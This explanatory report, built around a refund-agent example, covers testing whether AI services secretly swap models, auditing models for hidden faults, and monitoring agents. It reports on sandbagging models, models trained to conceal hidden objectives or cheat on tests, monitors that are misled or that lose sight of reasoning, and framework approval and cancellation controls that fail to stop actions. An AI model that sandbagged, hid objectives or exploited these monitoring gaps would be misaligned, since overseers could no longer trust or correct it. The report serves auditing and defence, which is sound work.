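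Early tests looked for a model's fingerprint in its style or its answers to a fixed list of questions. In work from 2025 that Cai and colleagues cite, a text classifier told different models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues tried such classifiers on *quantised* models, whose weights the provider has rounded to save memory, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Asking a model for its name revealed the family at best, and a system prompt could change the reply. In DIB-Bench, a fingerprint based on 40 questions picked the right model from three candidates 76.7% of the time. This fingerprint can't detect changes to the other five components, because those changes leave the model the same.

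Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, use facts at the edge of what a model knows. The name stands for "knowledge-boundary fingerprinting". Most models know the boiling point of water, and few give a consistent answer about a truly obscure compound. In between are questions to which one model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while others answer differently. The test has four steps:

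1. The auditor asks the official service to propose obscure numerical facts, such as boiling points, chromosome counts and drug half-lives, and turns them into short questions.
2. The auditor asks each question three times and keeps those with a consistent answer. Usually the auditor also drops questions that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
3. The auditor asks the remaining questions again and counts how often the official service contradicts itself. A 99% upper confidence bound on that rate becomes the allowance for noise.
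4. The auditor puts the questions to the suspect service and flags it if so many mismatches would occur less than 5% of the time under the allowance.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, 224 questions remained, and the official service gave inconsistent answers to three of them (1.3%). The upper bound on this rate is about 4.4%, so the test flags a service with 16 or more mismatches.

Fang and colleagues tested KBF on every pairing of 16 commercial models. It flagged all 155 swaps in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price tier, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of an unchanged service. In September 2026, they repeated the false-alarm tests on 28 models with new questions and again got none. Even if all 44 tests were independent, zero alarms would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6.6%. In 80 tests of the 16 models under five unusual prompt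 settings, KBF raised 2 false alarms, both on a budget model that often contradicted itself.

KBF missed 13 of 85 swaps to a more expensive model, though these misses would matter little to a customer who only wants value for money. It also flagged none of nine quantised services. Fang and colleagues count this as robustness, since an honest reseller may use a quantised version, but a customer who paid for full precision might count it as nine misses. A more sensitive question-by-question comparison distinguished four of the nine from the original.

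The official service can change as well. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 services after about six months, 10 still matched their old answers. The mismatch rate of the eleventh, GLM-5, had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor who kept using the old answers could have accused an honest GLM-5 reseller.

### Other tests of model identity

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe IRIS, which prompts a service for random numbers or strings. Models are bad at producing random output, and their biases differ from model to model. A classifier trained on samples from known models scores how atypical each reply is of the advertised model. Before contacting the suspect service, the auditor runs a small pilot on the known models to determine how many queries the audit needs.

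IRIS is sensitive to how a provider runs a model as well as to which model it runs. It flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers as different even though each pair offered the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to real differences in quantisation and low-level arithmetic code. IRIS would therefore suit a team that wants to detect any change from the exact configuration on which it tested its agent, while KBF would suit a team that only suspects a cheaper model. But when Fang and colleagues ran IRIS, it raised 4 false alarms in 16 tests of an unchanged service. They were comparing it with their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

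Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, need only ordinary replies from the service, but the auditor must hold the weights of the advertised model. The auditor runs that model on each reply and calculates

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Here sₜ is the *surprisal* of token t, the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives it. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the model's own text would have at that point. A reply with z above 3 is far more surprising than what the advertised model would normally write.

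Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, then counts the replies that score above 3. The limit for 200 replies was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the type of request. Mei and colleagues set this limit by running the advertised model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

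The highest false-alarm rate on 26 honest services was 6.9%. But a flag doesn't always mean a different model. One service openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

Two older tests did badly in these newer comparisons. *Model equality testing* compares samples of text from two services. *Rank-based uniformity testing* checks where a reply ranks among replies that the auditor generates from the advertised model. Fang and colleagues found that, under prompt settings like those of real applications, model equality testing caught all 60 swaps but also flagged the unchanged service in 29 of 30 tests. When Mei and colleagues adjusted both tests to tolerate the full range of honest settings, neither detected a service that replaced a tenth of its replies. A test that compares a service with one fixed configuration flags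 honest variation as cheating, and widening the test's tolerance can make it miss real cheating.

| Test | Queries in one audit | Token probabilities | What else the auditor needs | Result when only some requests go to a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBF, from Fang and colleagues | 105 to 681 questions, up to ten per request | None | The official service | 95% detection once 15% to 55% of requests go elsewhere, with two rounds |
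| IRIS, from Zhang and colleagues | Set by the pilot | None | Samples from the advertised model and likely substitutes | 85% detection on average at 30%, on selected pairs |
| API-TAIL, from Mei and colleagues | 200 | Calculated from the auditor's copy of the model | The weights | At least 69% detection at 10%, in 13 of 16 settings |
| Model equality testing, as adapted by Mei and colleagues | 200 | None | Samples from the advertised model | No detection at 10% |
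| Rank-based uniformity testing, as adapted by Mei and colleagues | 200 | Calculated from the auditor's copy of the model | The weights | No detection at 10% |

None of these tests needs token probabilities from the service. Cai and colleagues conclude that token probabilities give stronger guarantees than text alone, and seven of the eleven providers they listed returned at least some of them in March 2025. But a provider that returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens may withhold the most useful part. When Mei and colleagues restricted their own calculation to the top 20, detection on long replies fell from 69% to 8%, because the informative tokens were mostly unlikely ones.

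### When only some requests go to a substitute

A provider can also answer most requests with the advertised model and send the rest to a cheaper one. If a tenth of requests go to the substitute, the average difference between the outputs is a tenth as large as after a full swap, so by the N × ε bound an auditor needs more queries to detect it.

The results in the last column of the table come from different models and different kinds of substitute, so they can't be used to rank the tests. Fang and colleagues simulated a provider that splits requests between models by replaying stored answers, rather than auditing a live service. With one round of questions, KBF reached 95% detection only once between 22% and 75% of requests went to another model. A second round lowered that threshold to between 15% and 55%, so detection would still fall below 95% for a provider that diverted one request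 in ten.

More queries help API-TAIL too. With short replies, it detected one close substitute at a 10% share in a third of audits using 200 requests and in 62% using 400. But more queries didn't help in the hardest case, an older release of the advertised model served from its developer's own platform. With long replies, Mei and colleagues never detected that release at a 10% share using either 200 or 400 requests, though they detected the same release from another provider 69% of the time using 200.

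These figures also assume that the provider chooses requests at random. If the provider can recognise an audit and treat it differently, the auditor learns only how the provider responds to audits, not how it responds to ordinary users. Fang and colleagues recommend private questions that change between audits, and they tried several formats that look more like ordinary use. They don't claim that these measures protect against a provider that recognises every question.

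### How often services change

Fang and colleagues used KBF on 11 reseller platforms and flagged 12 of 42 services. At the 5% level, chance alone should produce about two flags at most in 42 tests. Ten of the twelve flags were for Claude models, the most expensive on the list. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. This pattern fits substitution rather well.

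Fang and colleagues say their results don't prove that a service ran a different model. A hidden prompt or a search tool behind the service could also change the answers, and nobody checked the platforms' records to confirm which model had run. The same doubt applies to a survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which about 45.8% of services from unofficial resellers failed a fingerprint check.

Neither figure is an estimate for AI services in general. A shop that buys directly from a model's developer faces a different risk from one that uses an anonymous reseller at a discount. DIB-Bench doesn't show how often such changes happen, because its changes were planted, and Su and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how often running systems drift from their declared configuration. There seems to be no good figure for changes to the shop's own prompt, tools and documents, although an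 unrecorded edit by a colleague is probably more likely than a secret swap of the model.

### Signed records and hardware attestation

A hash comparison is only as trustworthy as the manifest that lists the expected hashes. Fisa (2026) makes this point in *Caleta* about a program that checks a local model's file before running it. A match shows that the file agrees with the expected hash, but not who supplied that hash. Anyone who can replace both the file and the manifest can make them agree.

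A digital signature fills part of this gap. The publisher signs the manifest with a secret key, and the shop can then check that the list came from the holder of that key and that nobody has edited it since. The shop must still trust the publisher to protect the key and list the right files. If a closed model's provider signed a statement of which version had answered each request, the shop could use it as evidence in a dispute, though the statement could still be false.

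A signature on the file list also doesn't show what ran later. Fisa points out that somebody could replace the model file after Caleta checks it but before the model program loads it. Caleta can also write a record of each run, but the program that does the work writes the record itself and doesn't sign it. Fisa accepts that such a record proves nothing to a third party. A signature would show which program wrote the record, but not whether its contents are true.

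Hardware attestation is meant to address that problem. The model runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the rest, and the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded there. A customer could then check what the provider had loaded without taking the provider's word for it. According to Cai and colleagues, attestation reduces performance less than *zero-knowledge proofs*, which prove mathematically that a computation ran correctly without revealing the weights, but it requires particular hardware and a provider willing to use it. Fang and colleagues consider both methods stronger than any test of behaviour, once a provider has deployed them.

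Su and colleagues suggest that evaluation reports list each component's hash and state whether the evaluator got it from the operator's declaration, a signed build record or attestation. For the refund agent, the shop could declare its prompt and tools, but only the provider could offer attestation for the model.

With attestation, the customer must trust the hardware maker, because the measurement depends on the maker's design and keys. Someone must also state which measurement the advertised model should produce. If the model's weights are secret, the customer must still rely on the provider for that value, unless the provider lets an outside auditor examine the model and publish the value.

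## Experiments on how much a monitor needs to see

If a provider lets an auditor in to measure a closed model, the auditor could also test the model's weights directly. Researchers disagree about how much an audit loses without access to the weights. In experiments by several groups that varied what an auditor or monitor could see, more access helped less consistently than one might expect.

### The dispute over black-box audits

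Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. Auditors also can't tell from queries which part of a system produced a result. If the refund agent rejects a forged note from the manager, the auditor can't tell whether the model recognised the forgery or a filter blocked the message. The results also depend on which questions the auditor chose, and a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the fault. Casper and colleagues also consider explanations of a model's behaviour unreliable when they are based only on its outputs.

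An auditor with the weights can search for such failures more efficiently. Training the model a little further can also reveal a dangerous ability it doesn't normally show. Documentation and training data help trace a fault to its source.

Cen and Alur instead ask what auditors can prove with each kind of access. Models that share the same training data, training procedure or architecture can behave very differently depending on the developer's other choices, so only the trained model shows how the system behaves. They therefore consider queries, which they compare to crash-testing a car, nearly indispensable to an audit. They accept that many audits need more, such as token probabilities, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest. But they think full access is often unnecessary, because an audit procedure meant for many systems can't be tailored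 to each one.

They also treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which helps show when queries are enough. Suppose the rule is that the refund agent may overpay at most one customer in 1,000. If the auditor presumes compliance, the shop gains nothing by handing over more evidence, whereas if the auditor presumes a violation, the shop has to disprove it. To do that at a 5% error rate, the agent would have to handle about 3,000 random test complaints without an overpayment, since 0.999^3000 is just under 0.05. Neither test requires the weights, because anyone can count overpayments. Queries are much weaker evidence about why the agent overpays, or about what it would do with an input nobody thought to try.

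Cen and Alur go too far when they say that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Apollo Research (2026) cites this as a reason for outside evaluators to have access to internals, including the ability to alter activations during a test, as happened in the alignment tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from such access, but the argument seems right for any test in which a model might have a reason to behave well.

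### Two auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and other groups try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one at Anthropic in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training was scored, and they had trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

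A determined team can uncover a hidden objective even when the model doesn't disclose it. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill, and the same people couldn't repeat the game once they knew the answer. The teams also had no models without a hidden objective to examine, so the game couldn't measure how often they would report one that wasn't there.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added innocent models. (*Sandbagging* means scoring below one's real ability on a test.) Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. It gave the innocent ones odd but harmless habits. The blue team had to work out which were which, in two phases:

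| Phase | What the blue team could use | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcripts, prompts, and classifiers that read activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | The same models, with permission to train them | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. It had relied too much on transcripts and prompts, where the harmless habits looked suspicious. The activation classifiers flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms, and the team couldn't tell which results to trust.

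Training helped more. A single correct demonstration of the task restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. Training was less useful for detecting sandbagging than for removing it, because it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. A higher score after training therefore didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

With five models, guessing by coin toss would get two or fewer right half the time, so these scores can't rank the methods. Taylor and colleagues also let the red team train the fault directly into the models, which may make it harder to find than one that arises by accident. In an easier trial game with five other models, methods using transcripts and prompts mostly worked.

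### A larger comparison of auditing tools

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent to get more than a handful of results. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described it. Then they used a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess.

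The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
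| Summaries from an automated auditor, Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Sampling tools that the agent operates itself | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same tools with a second model writing many varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to weights or activations. On the easiest group of models, five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

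The agent often failed to use the information it had, so this result doesn't show that activations contain less information than outputs. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool showed that the model's activations related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Raw readings of activations were too long and noisy to use until Sheshadri and colleagues filtered them in several stages. A more capable investigator might benefit more from seeing activations.

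The 58.0% also depends on how the models were trained. It came from a tool that has the target continue plain text, and models trained on documents about their own behaviour tend to reproduce those documents. On those models, the tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. On models trained with example conversations and the stronger method for discouraging confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

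An outside auditor may not be able to use these black-box tools, which work by changing the format of the text that the model reads or by writing the start of its reply. Sheshadri and colleagues could do this because they ran the models themselves. A commercial chat service adds the formatting on its own servers and may not let customers change it. An auditor limited to ordinary chat would get a result closer to the 35.5% in the first row.

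Narrow faults are even harder to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models trained to favour one particular party in certain situations. Five black-box techniques had a detection rate of 0% at the first three levels of auditor knowledge, even when the auditors knew what kind of situation triggered the behaviour, though not whom the model favoured. This resembles the voucher fault, where a list of old codes would have helped an evaluator more than thousands of extra queries.

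### How a stand-in scorer rates a refund

The auditors in these games were looking for a lasting fault in a model. For a shop that runs an agent, the more immediate question is whether the refund the agent just proposed is a mistake. The model's own token probabilities might help, but closed services mostly hide them from customers. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, uses a different model's probabilities instead.

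Their stand-in scorer is an open-weight model, usually Qwen3-32B or a smaller relative. It runs in a sidecar and reads what the agent read: the conversation, the description of the tools and the proposed call. It needs no extra training. Zhao and colleagues describe four main ways to get a score from it:

| Score | What the stand-in scorer computes | Question it answers about the refund |
|---|---|---|
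| Teacher forcing | The probability of each value in the agent's exact call | How likely is "400" after this conversation? |
| Request-PMI | How much the user's request raises that probability | Does the complaint make "400" any likelier? |
| Verdict | The probability of YES rather than NO when asked whether the call is correct | Does this refund look right as a whole? |
| Tool-choice competition | The probability of the chosen function compared with its alternatives | Should this have been a replacement instead? |

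PMI stands for *pointwise mutual information*, calculated here as

ln P(value | everything) − ln P(value | everything except the request).

Suppose the scorer gives "40" a probability of 0.9 with the complaint and 0.05 without it. The score for "40" is ln 0.9 − ln 0.05, or about 2.9. If "400" has a probability of 0.02 with the complaint and 0.01 without it, its score is about 0.7. The subtraction matters because some values, such as a default setting, are likely regardless of what the user asked for, so their high probability is poor evidence that they are right.

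The scores detect different errors. Verdicts work best when a call is wrong as a whole, while teacher forcing and request-PMI work better when one value is wrong. On calls where the user had left out required information, the verdict did little better than guessing. A team that can't predict which errors its agent will make can average the rankings from several scores. In six kinds of task, the AUROC of that average (the chance that a correct action scores higher than a wrong one) was never more than 0.019 below that of the best available score.

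### What the stand-in scorer achieved

On 139 solutions to hard coding problems, the agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.598, while the stand-in's verdict had an AUROC of 0.825. The stand-in therefore ranked a correct solution above a wrong one about five times in six. The difference makes sense if judging code is easier than writing it.

But that stand-in was a large open model, not one of the small ones that let the method run on little compute. Over 2,439 actions from five other datasets, the small scorer's verdict beat the agent's stated confidence by an average of only 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.043). The average includes some larger gains. When three other agents made single tool calls, request-PMI beat their stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.28.

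A shop could instead ask the agent the same question several times and trust the answers that agree. Zhao and colleagues tried this with five samples per call. Two closed models gave the same call in 94% to 96% of the repeats, including when the call was wrong, so agreement did little to separate right calls from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the stand-in. For two open models whose answers varied more, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81 and the stand-in had no clear advantage. Resampling also requires several extra runs of the expensive model.

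Zhao and colleagues found that scoring one call took a median of 123 milliseconds for the verdict and 159 for teacher forcing. They used a 14-billion-parameter scorer on one GPU, with about 1,500 tokens of context, and scored one call at a time. Operators with heavy traffic should expect to wait longer or use more hardware.

Zhao and colleagues suggest running the scorer while the tool runs, which removes the delay. But a refund could then go out before its score arrives, so a shop that wants to hold doubtful refunds has to wait the extra sixth of a second. The design also lets a tool call proceed without a score when the scorer takes too long.

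Suppose the shop accepts the higher-scoring half of the calls and sends the rest to a person. On one large set of tool-use tasks, this raised the share of accepted actions that were correct from 69.2% to 74.3%, so about a quarter of the actions that nobody reviewed were still wrong.

### Where the stand-in scorer lost or failed

Zhao and colleagues also tried showing the score to the agent after each step, to see whether it would correct itself. On a set of command-line tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 39.9% to 51.8%. A random number in place of the score gave 44.0%, so the score itself seems to have helped. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, success rose from 59.5% to 73.1% with the score and to 72.7% with a random number, so the score itself seems to have added little. Errors in AppWorld mostly produce an error message, so the agent already has that information.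 Half of the wrong steps in the command-line tasks produced no error text.

A more dangerous failure is that the scores can be reversed, with wrong calls scoring higher than correct ones. Suppose most refunds at the shop are for the full price. The scorer may then assign a higher probability to a full refund than to a partial one, even when the customer only lost a lid. Teacher forcing would give the wrong call the higher score, and a gate built on it would pass the mistakes and stop the correct refunds. Zhao and colleagues found such reversals in some kinds of task. They recommend checking the direction of the scores on labelled examples from each kind of task, so someone has to label past calls even though the method needs no training.

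On other tasks, the stand-in did only as well as the agent's stated confidence. Both predicted errors in database queries fairly well. Zhao and colleagues make no per-call claim for tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, because the failures there are mostly omissions. A scorer that rates proposed calls has nothing to rate when the agent fails to issue a refund. This is a serious limit for a shop, since its refund agent does customer service.

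The method also assumes that an action and its context contain enough information to judge the action. The scorer can't detect that $400 is too much unless the conversation or the order record includes the price of the kettle. When the price is included, a wrapper that compares the two numbers is faster and more reliable. A stand-in scorer is probably most useful for judgements that nobody can write as a rule, such as whether the agent picked the right item from a confused complaint.

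### What reasoning text adds to a record of actions

Many monitors read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of command-line coding tasks that agents either solved honestly or passed without doing the intended work. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) reports that removing the reasoning lowered a monitor's AUROC from 0.97 to 0.92.

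Shiromani and Richter show that this small average loss combines two kinds of case. In about 77% of the 1,095 instances of cheating they studied, the commands alone were enough to reveal it. In the other 23%, one monitor caught the cheating with the reasoning and another missed it without. A monitor that saw both the commands and the reasoning caught 96% of this second group. The group's size depends on the monitors and thresholds used to define it, and ranged from about 10% to 44% when these were changed.

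The refund agent could fall into either group. If it refunds $400 for a $40 kettle, the mistake is visible in the action. But a $40 refund for a kettle that arrived in perfect condition looks normal, and the monitor might recognise the mistake only if the agent had written that it wanted to end the conversation quickly.

Other experiments found a much larger difference. In *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025), models carried out a harmful side task without trying to conceal their reasoning. Monitors that read only the reasoning detected about 96% to 98% of cases, while those that read only the actions detected 8% to 20%. The benefit of seeing the reasoning evidently depends on how suspicious the actions already look, so a figure from one kind of task is a poor guide to another.

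A model's final answer is a poor substitute for its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer didn't. In 11.8% of all cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

Tests can also exaggerate how well these monitors check reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave eight monitors the correct answer alongside the reasoning. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faulty and sound reasoning, rose from 0.637 without the answer to 0.796 with it. The monitors became much better at flagging reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but there was no evidence that they got better at finding errors in reasoning that reached the right answer. When they were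 given a false answer as the correct one, they flagged far more sound reasoning as faulty. A shop has no answer key for a live complaint, so the lower figure is the better guide for it.

Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor less accurate. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), a small monitor correctly flagged some answers when it saw only the answer, but accepted them when it also read the model's justification. These cases became more common as training went on. One precaution is to run a second check that sees only the action.

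### Signs that this advantage can shrink

Reasoning text helps a monitor only if the model does its important thinking there. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what the largest developers have disclosed about this. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, and said Astra can do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its Mythos-class models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, but said the reasoning remained legible and informative.

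These disclosures show an effect in the same direction, but outsiders can't compare its size across companies because each ran its own private tests. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five indicators, including the one a buyer of monitoring would most want, which is how much a monitor's performance improves when it reads the reasoning as well as the actions. Each of the three developers had left out at least one indicator, although every indicator had appeared in at least one company's reports.

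Experiments on smaller models suggest several ways the gain could change. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) compared the open model gpt-oss-20b with a version whose reasoning was easier to control. The modified version revealed less even when nobody had told it to hide anything, and it apparently completed side tasks without mentioning them. Its reasoning was also shorter, but on several tests it still revealed less when the texts compared were of similar length.

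*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers several times, which lets them compute more before writing each word. On five of the tasks, scores for monitors that read only the reasoning stayed fairly stable as the number of loops grew. Monitors that read only the actions sometimes did much worse. On one legal task, their score for a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 93% to 32% as the loops increased from four to eight, while their score for a 2.6-billion-parameter model stayed above 95%. These results suggest that extra internal computation doesn't always make reasoning text less useful to monitors, but the models are much smaller than Astra.

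Some experimental models replace written reasoning with internal states that nobody can read directly. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether monitors could still tell that a model had relied on a hint. The monitors' success depended more on the task and on their access to internals than on whether the reasoning was written out. This is encouraging for a provider, which can examine the internal states, but not for an outside customer, who would lose the written reasoning and could not see the internal states.

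### What outside customers can read

Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI get at most a summary of the model's reasoning. The summary may omit the one sentence that would have revealed the problem, so results for monitors that read raw reasoning may not hold for monitors that read summaries.

Shiromani and Richter ran experiments that are closer to a customer's position. They studied the messages the agent wrote between its commands, which may differ from the model's hidden reasoning. The refund shop can collect the same kind of text by having its agent explain each refund before issuing it. But the agent would be writing for a reader, so its explanation might leave out parts of its private reasoning.

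Davies and Bearman propose that developers give qualified third parties the raw reasoning and enough detail about the architecture to check whether the model also reasons in other ways. They acknowledge that competitors could train their own models on the raw reasoning and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. Limiting access to a few auditors would reduce both risks, but it wouldn't help the shop monitor its own agent day to day.

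### Internal signals without the weights

Casper and colleagues describe a compromise between queries and full access, which they call *de facto white-box* access. The auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a design for this with three parts:

1. Protected hardware runs the model, so that the evaluator can use it without being able to copy it.
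2. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the evaluator signals from inside the model. For the refund agent, a signal might be a score for how closely its activations resemble those of a model that is lying.
3. A controlled exit checks and limits what leaves, because enough detailed readings could help someone reconstruct the model.

The proposal considers the protected hardware ready for production. The interface is still a design that somebody has to build and test.

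A small trial has shown that part of the arrangement can work. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, ran an evaluation inside a secure enclave. Each side could approve or refuse every computation, and the run took less than two hours. The model was GPT-2, which is small and public, and the questions were also public. The trial tested the procedure for sharing control, but did not show that it would work for a model hundreds of times larger or that a company would trust it with real secrets.

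The designers of an interface must also predict which signals evaluators will need, and the auditing experiments give some reason to doubt that they can. Sheshadri and colleagues had to revise their white-box tools repeatedly before an agent could use them, and a fixed set of signals would make such revision harder. In the sandbagging game, the most useful form of access was permission to train the model, which an interface that only returns readings wouldn't provide. Limits on what the interface may release are another problem, because the detail that helps an evaluator find a fault may be the same detail that the provider wants to keep private.

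Even a good interface would let the evaluator examine only the copy of the model that the provider loaded. Hardware attestation can identify that copy, but the evaluator would still need evidence that customers receive the same one, with the same prompts and filters around it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems in most third-party evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says academics now largely agree that deeper access permits more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make such access possible. It also says developers have deployed much less of that infrastructure than the technology allows.

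## Experiments on stopping an action in time

For some checks, such as a manager's approval of large refunds, whether the action waits for the result matters more than what the monitor can see. Most agent frameworks offer an approval step and ways to cancel a run or limit its time. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls actually stop actions.

### An approval step that pauses only one branch

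Khan, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, tested six open-source frameworks in versions from around July 2026: LangGraph, its JavaScript port LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan ran small scripted workflows without a model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. A control failed if an action it should have prevented took effect.

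CrewAI lets a person review a tool's work only after the tool has run. The other five frameworks have an approval stage before execution, but in all five, one action could run while another in the same step was waiting for approval.

Suppose the refund agent decides to refund $400 for the cracked kettle and pay the customer $30 for return postage. The shop requires a manager's approval for refunds.

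1. The framework starts both actions in the same step, on separate branches.
2. The refund branch reaches the approval request and pauses.
3. The postage branch has nothing to wait for, so it pays the $30.
4. The step ends, and the framework asks the manager for a decision.
5. The manager suspects that the customer invented the complaint and rejects the request. The shop keeps the $400, but the $30 has gone.

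A faster manager wouldn't help, because the payment goes out before the framework can receive an answer. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds and got the same result every time.

The shop never asked for approval of the postage, so the framework arguably worked as configured. Khan accepts that no framework formally promises to stop everything, and describes the problem as a mismatch between what the controls' names and documentation suggest and what happens. The mismatch is most serious when a developer puts the approval request on one branch and the refund on another, because the manager is then deciding about a payment that has already gone out.

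In a test of 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request, in the same step, took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the request on the same branch did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. A developer can therefore rely on the pause to hold back a refund placed after the approval request on the same branch, but not to hold back parallel actions in the same step as the request.

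### Resumption, cancellation and timeouts

The frameworks differed more on the other controls.

| Framework | Unapproved action runs during the pause | Action repeats after resumption | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
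| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval step before execution | Not tested | Yes, on a worker thread | No, but the timeout error arrives late |

The repeats happen because LangGraph runs the paused step again from the beginning after an approval, so anything the step did before it asked for approval happens twice. If the agent pays a customer $40 and then asks a manager whether it may add $20, the customer gets the $40 again when the manager answers. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI keep the results of finished work and don't repeat it.

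Cancellation failed when the tool was running on a *worker thread*, a separate line of execution inside the same program. The person who cancelled was told that the run had stopped, but the tool then completed its action. Tools written to pause and hand back control could be cancelled cleanly in the Python frameworks where Khan tested them, but in JavaScript even these tools carried on. The shop's staff can't tell from a cancel button which kind of tool it controls.

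Timeouts had a similar problem. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set an ordinary Python deadline, and the action still took effect after the deadline error. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action had finished, then reported the timeout. OpenAI's SDK did not allow its timeout on a tool that it couldn't interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but avoids falsely assuring them that the timeout would stop the tool.

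### How often models trigger the failure

A framework can run two actions in parallel only if they are requested together. Khan wrote ten tasks and measured how often a model requested a sensitive action and a harmless lookup in the same turn. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

Khan then ran four models 300 times each on the three tasks that had triggered this most, with LangGraph carrying out the actions. The sensitive action ran during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model.

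Whenever a model made the combined request, the test workflow put the approval request on one branch and the sensitive action on another. Every such run was therefore almost certain to fail, as Khan acknowledges, so the figure of 215 mostly measures how often models combined requests on tasks chosen for that purpose. If a developer had instead attached the approval to the sensitive tool itself, probably only the harmless lookup would have run early.

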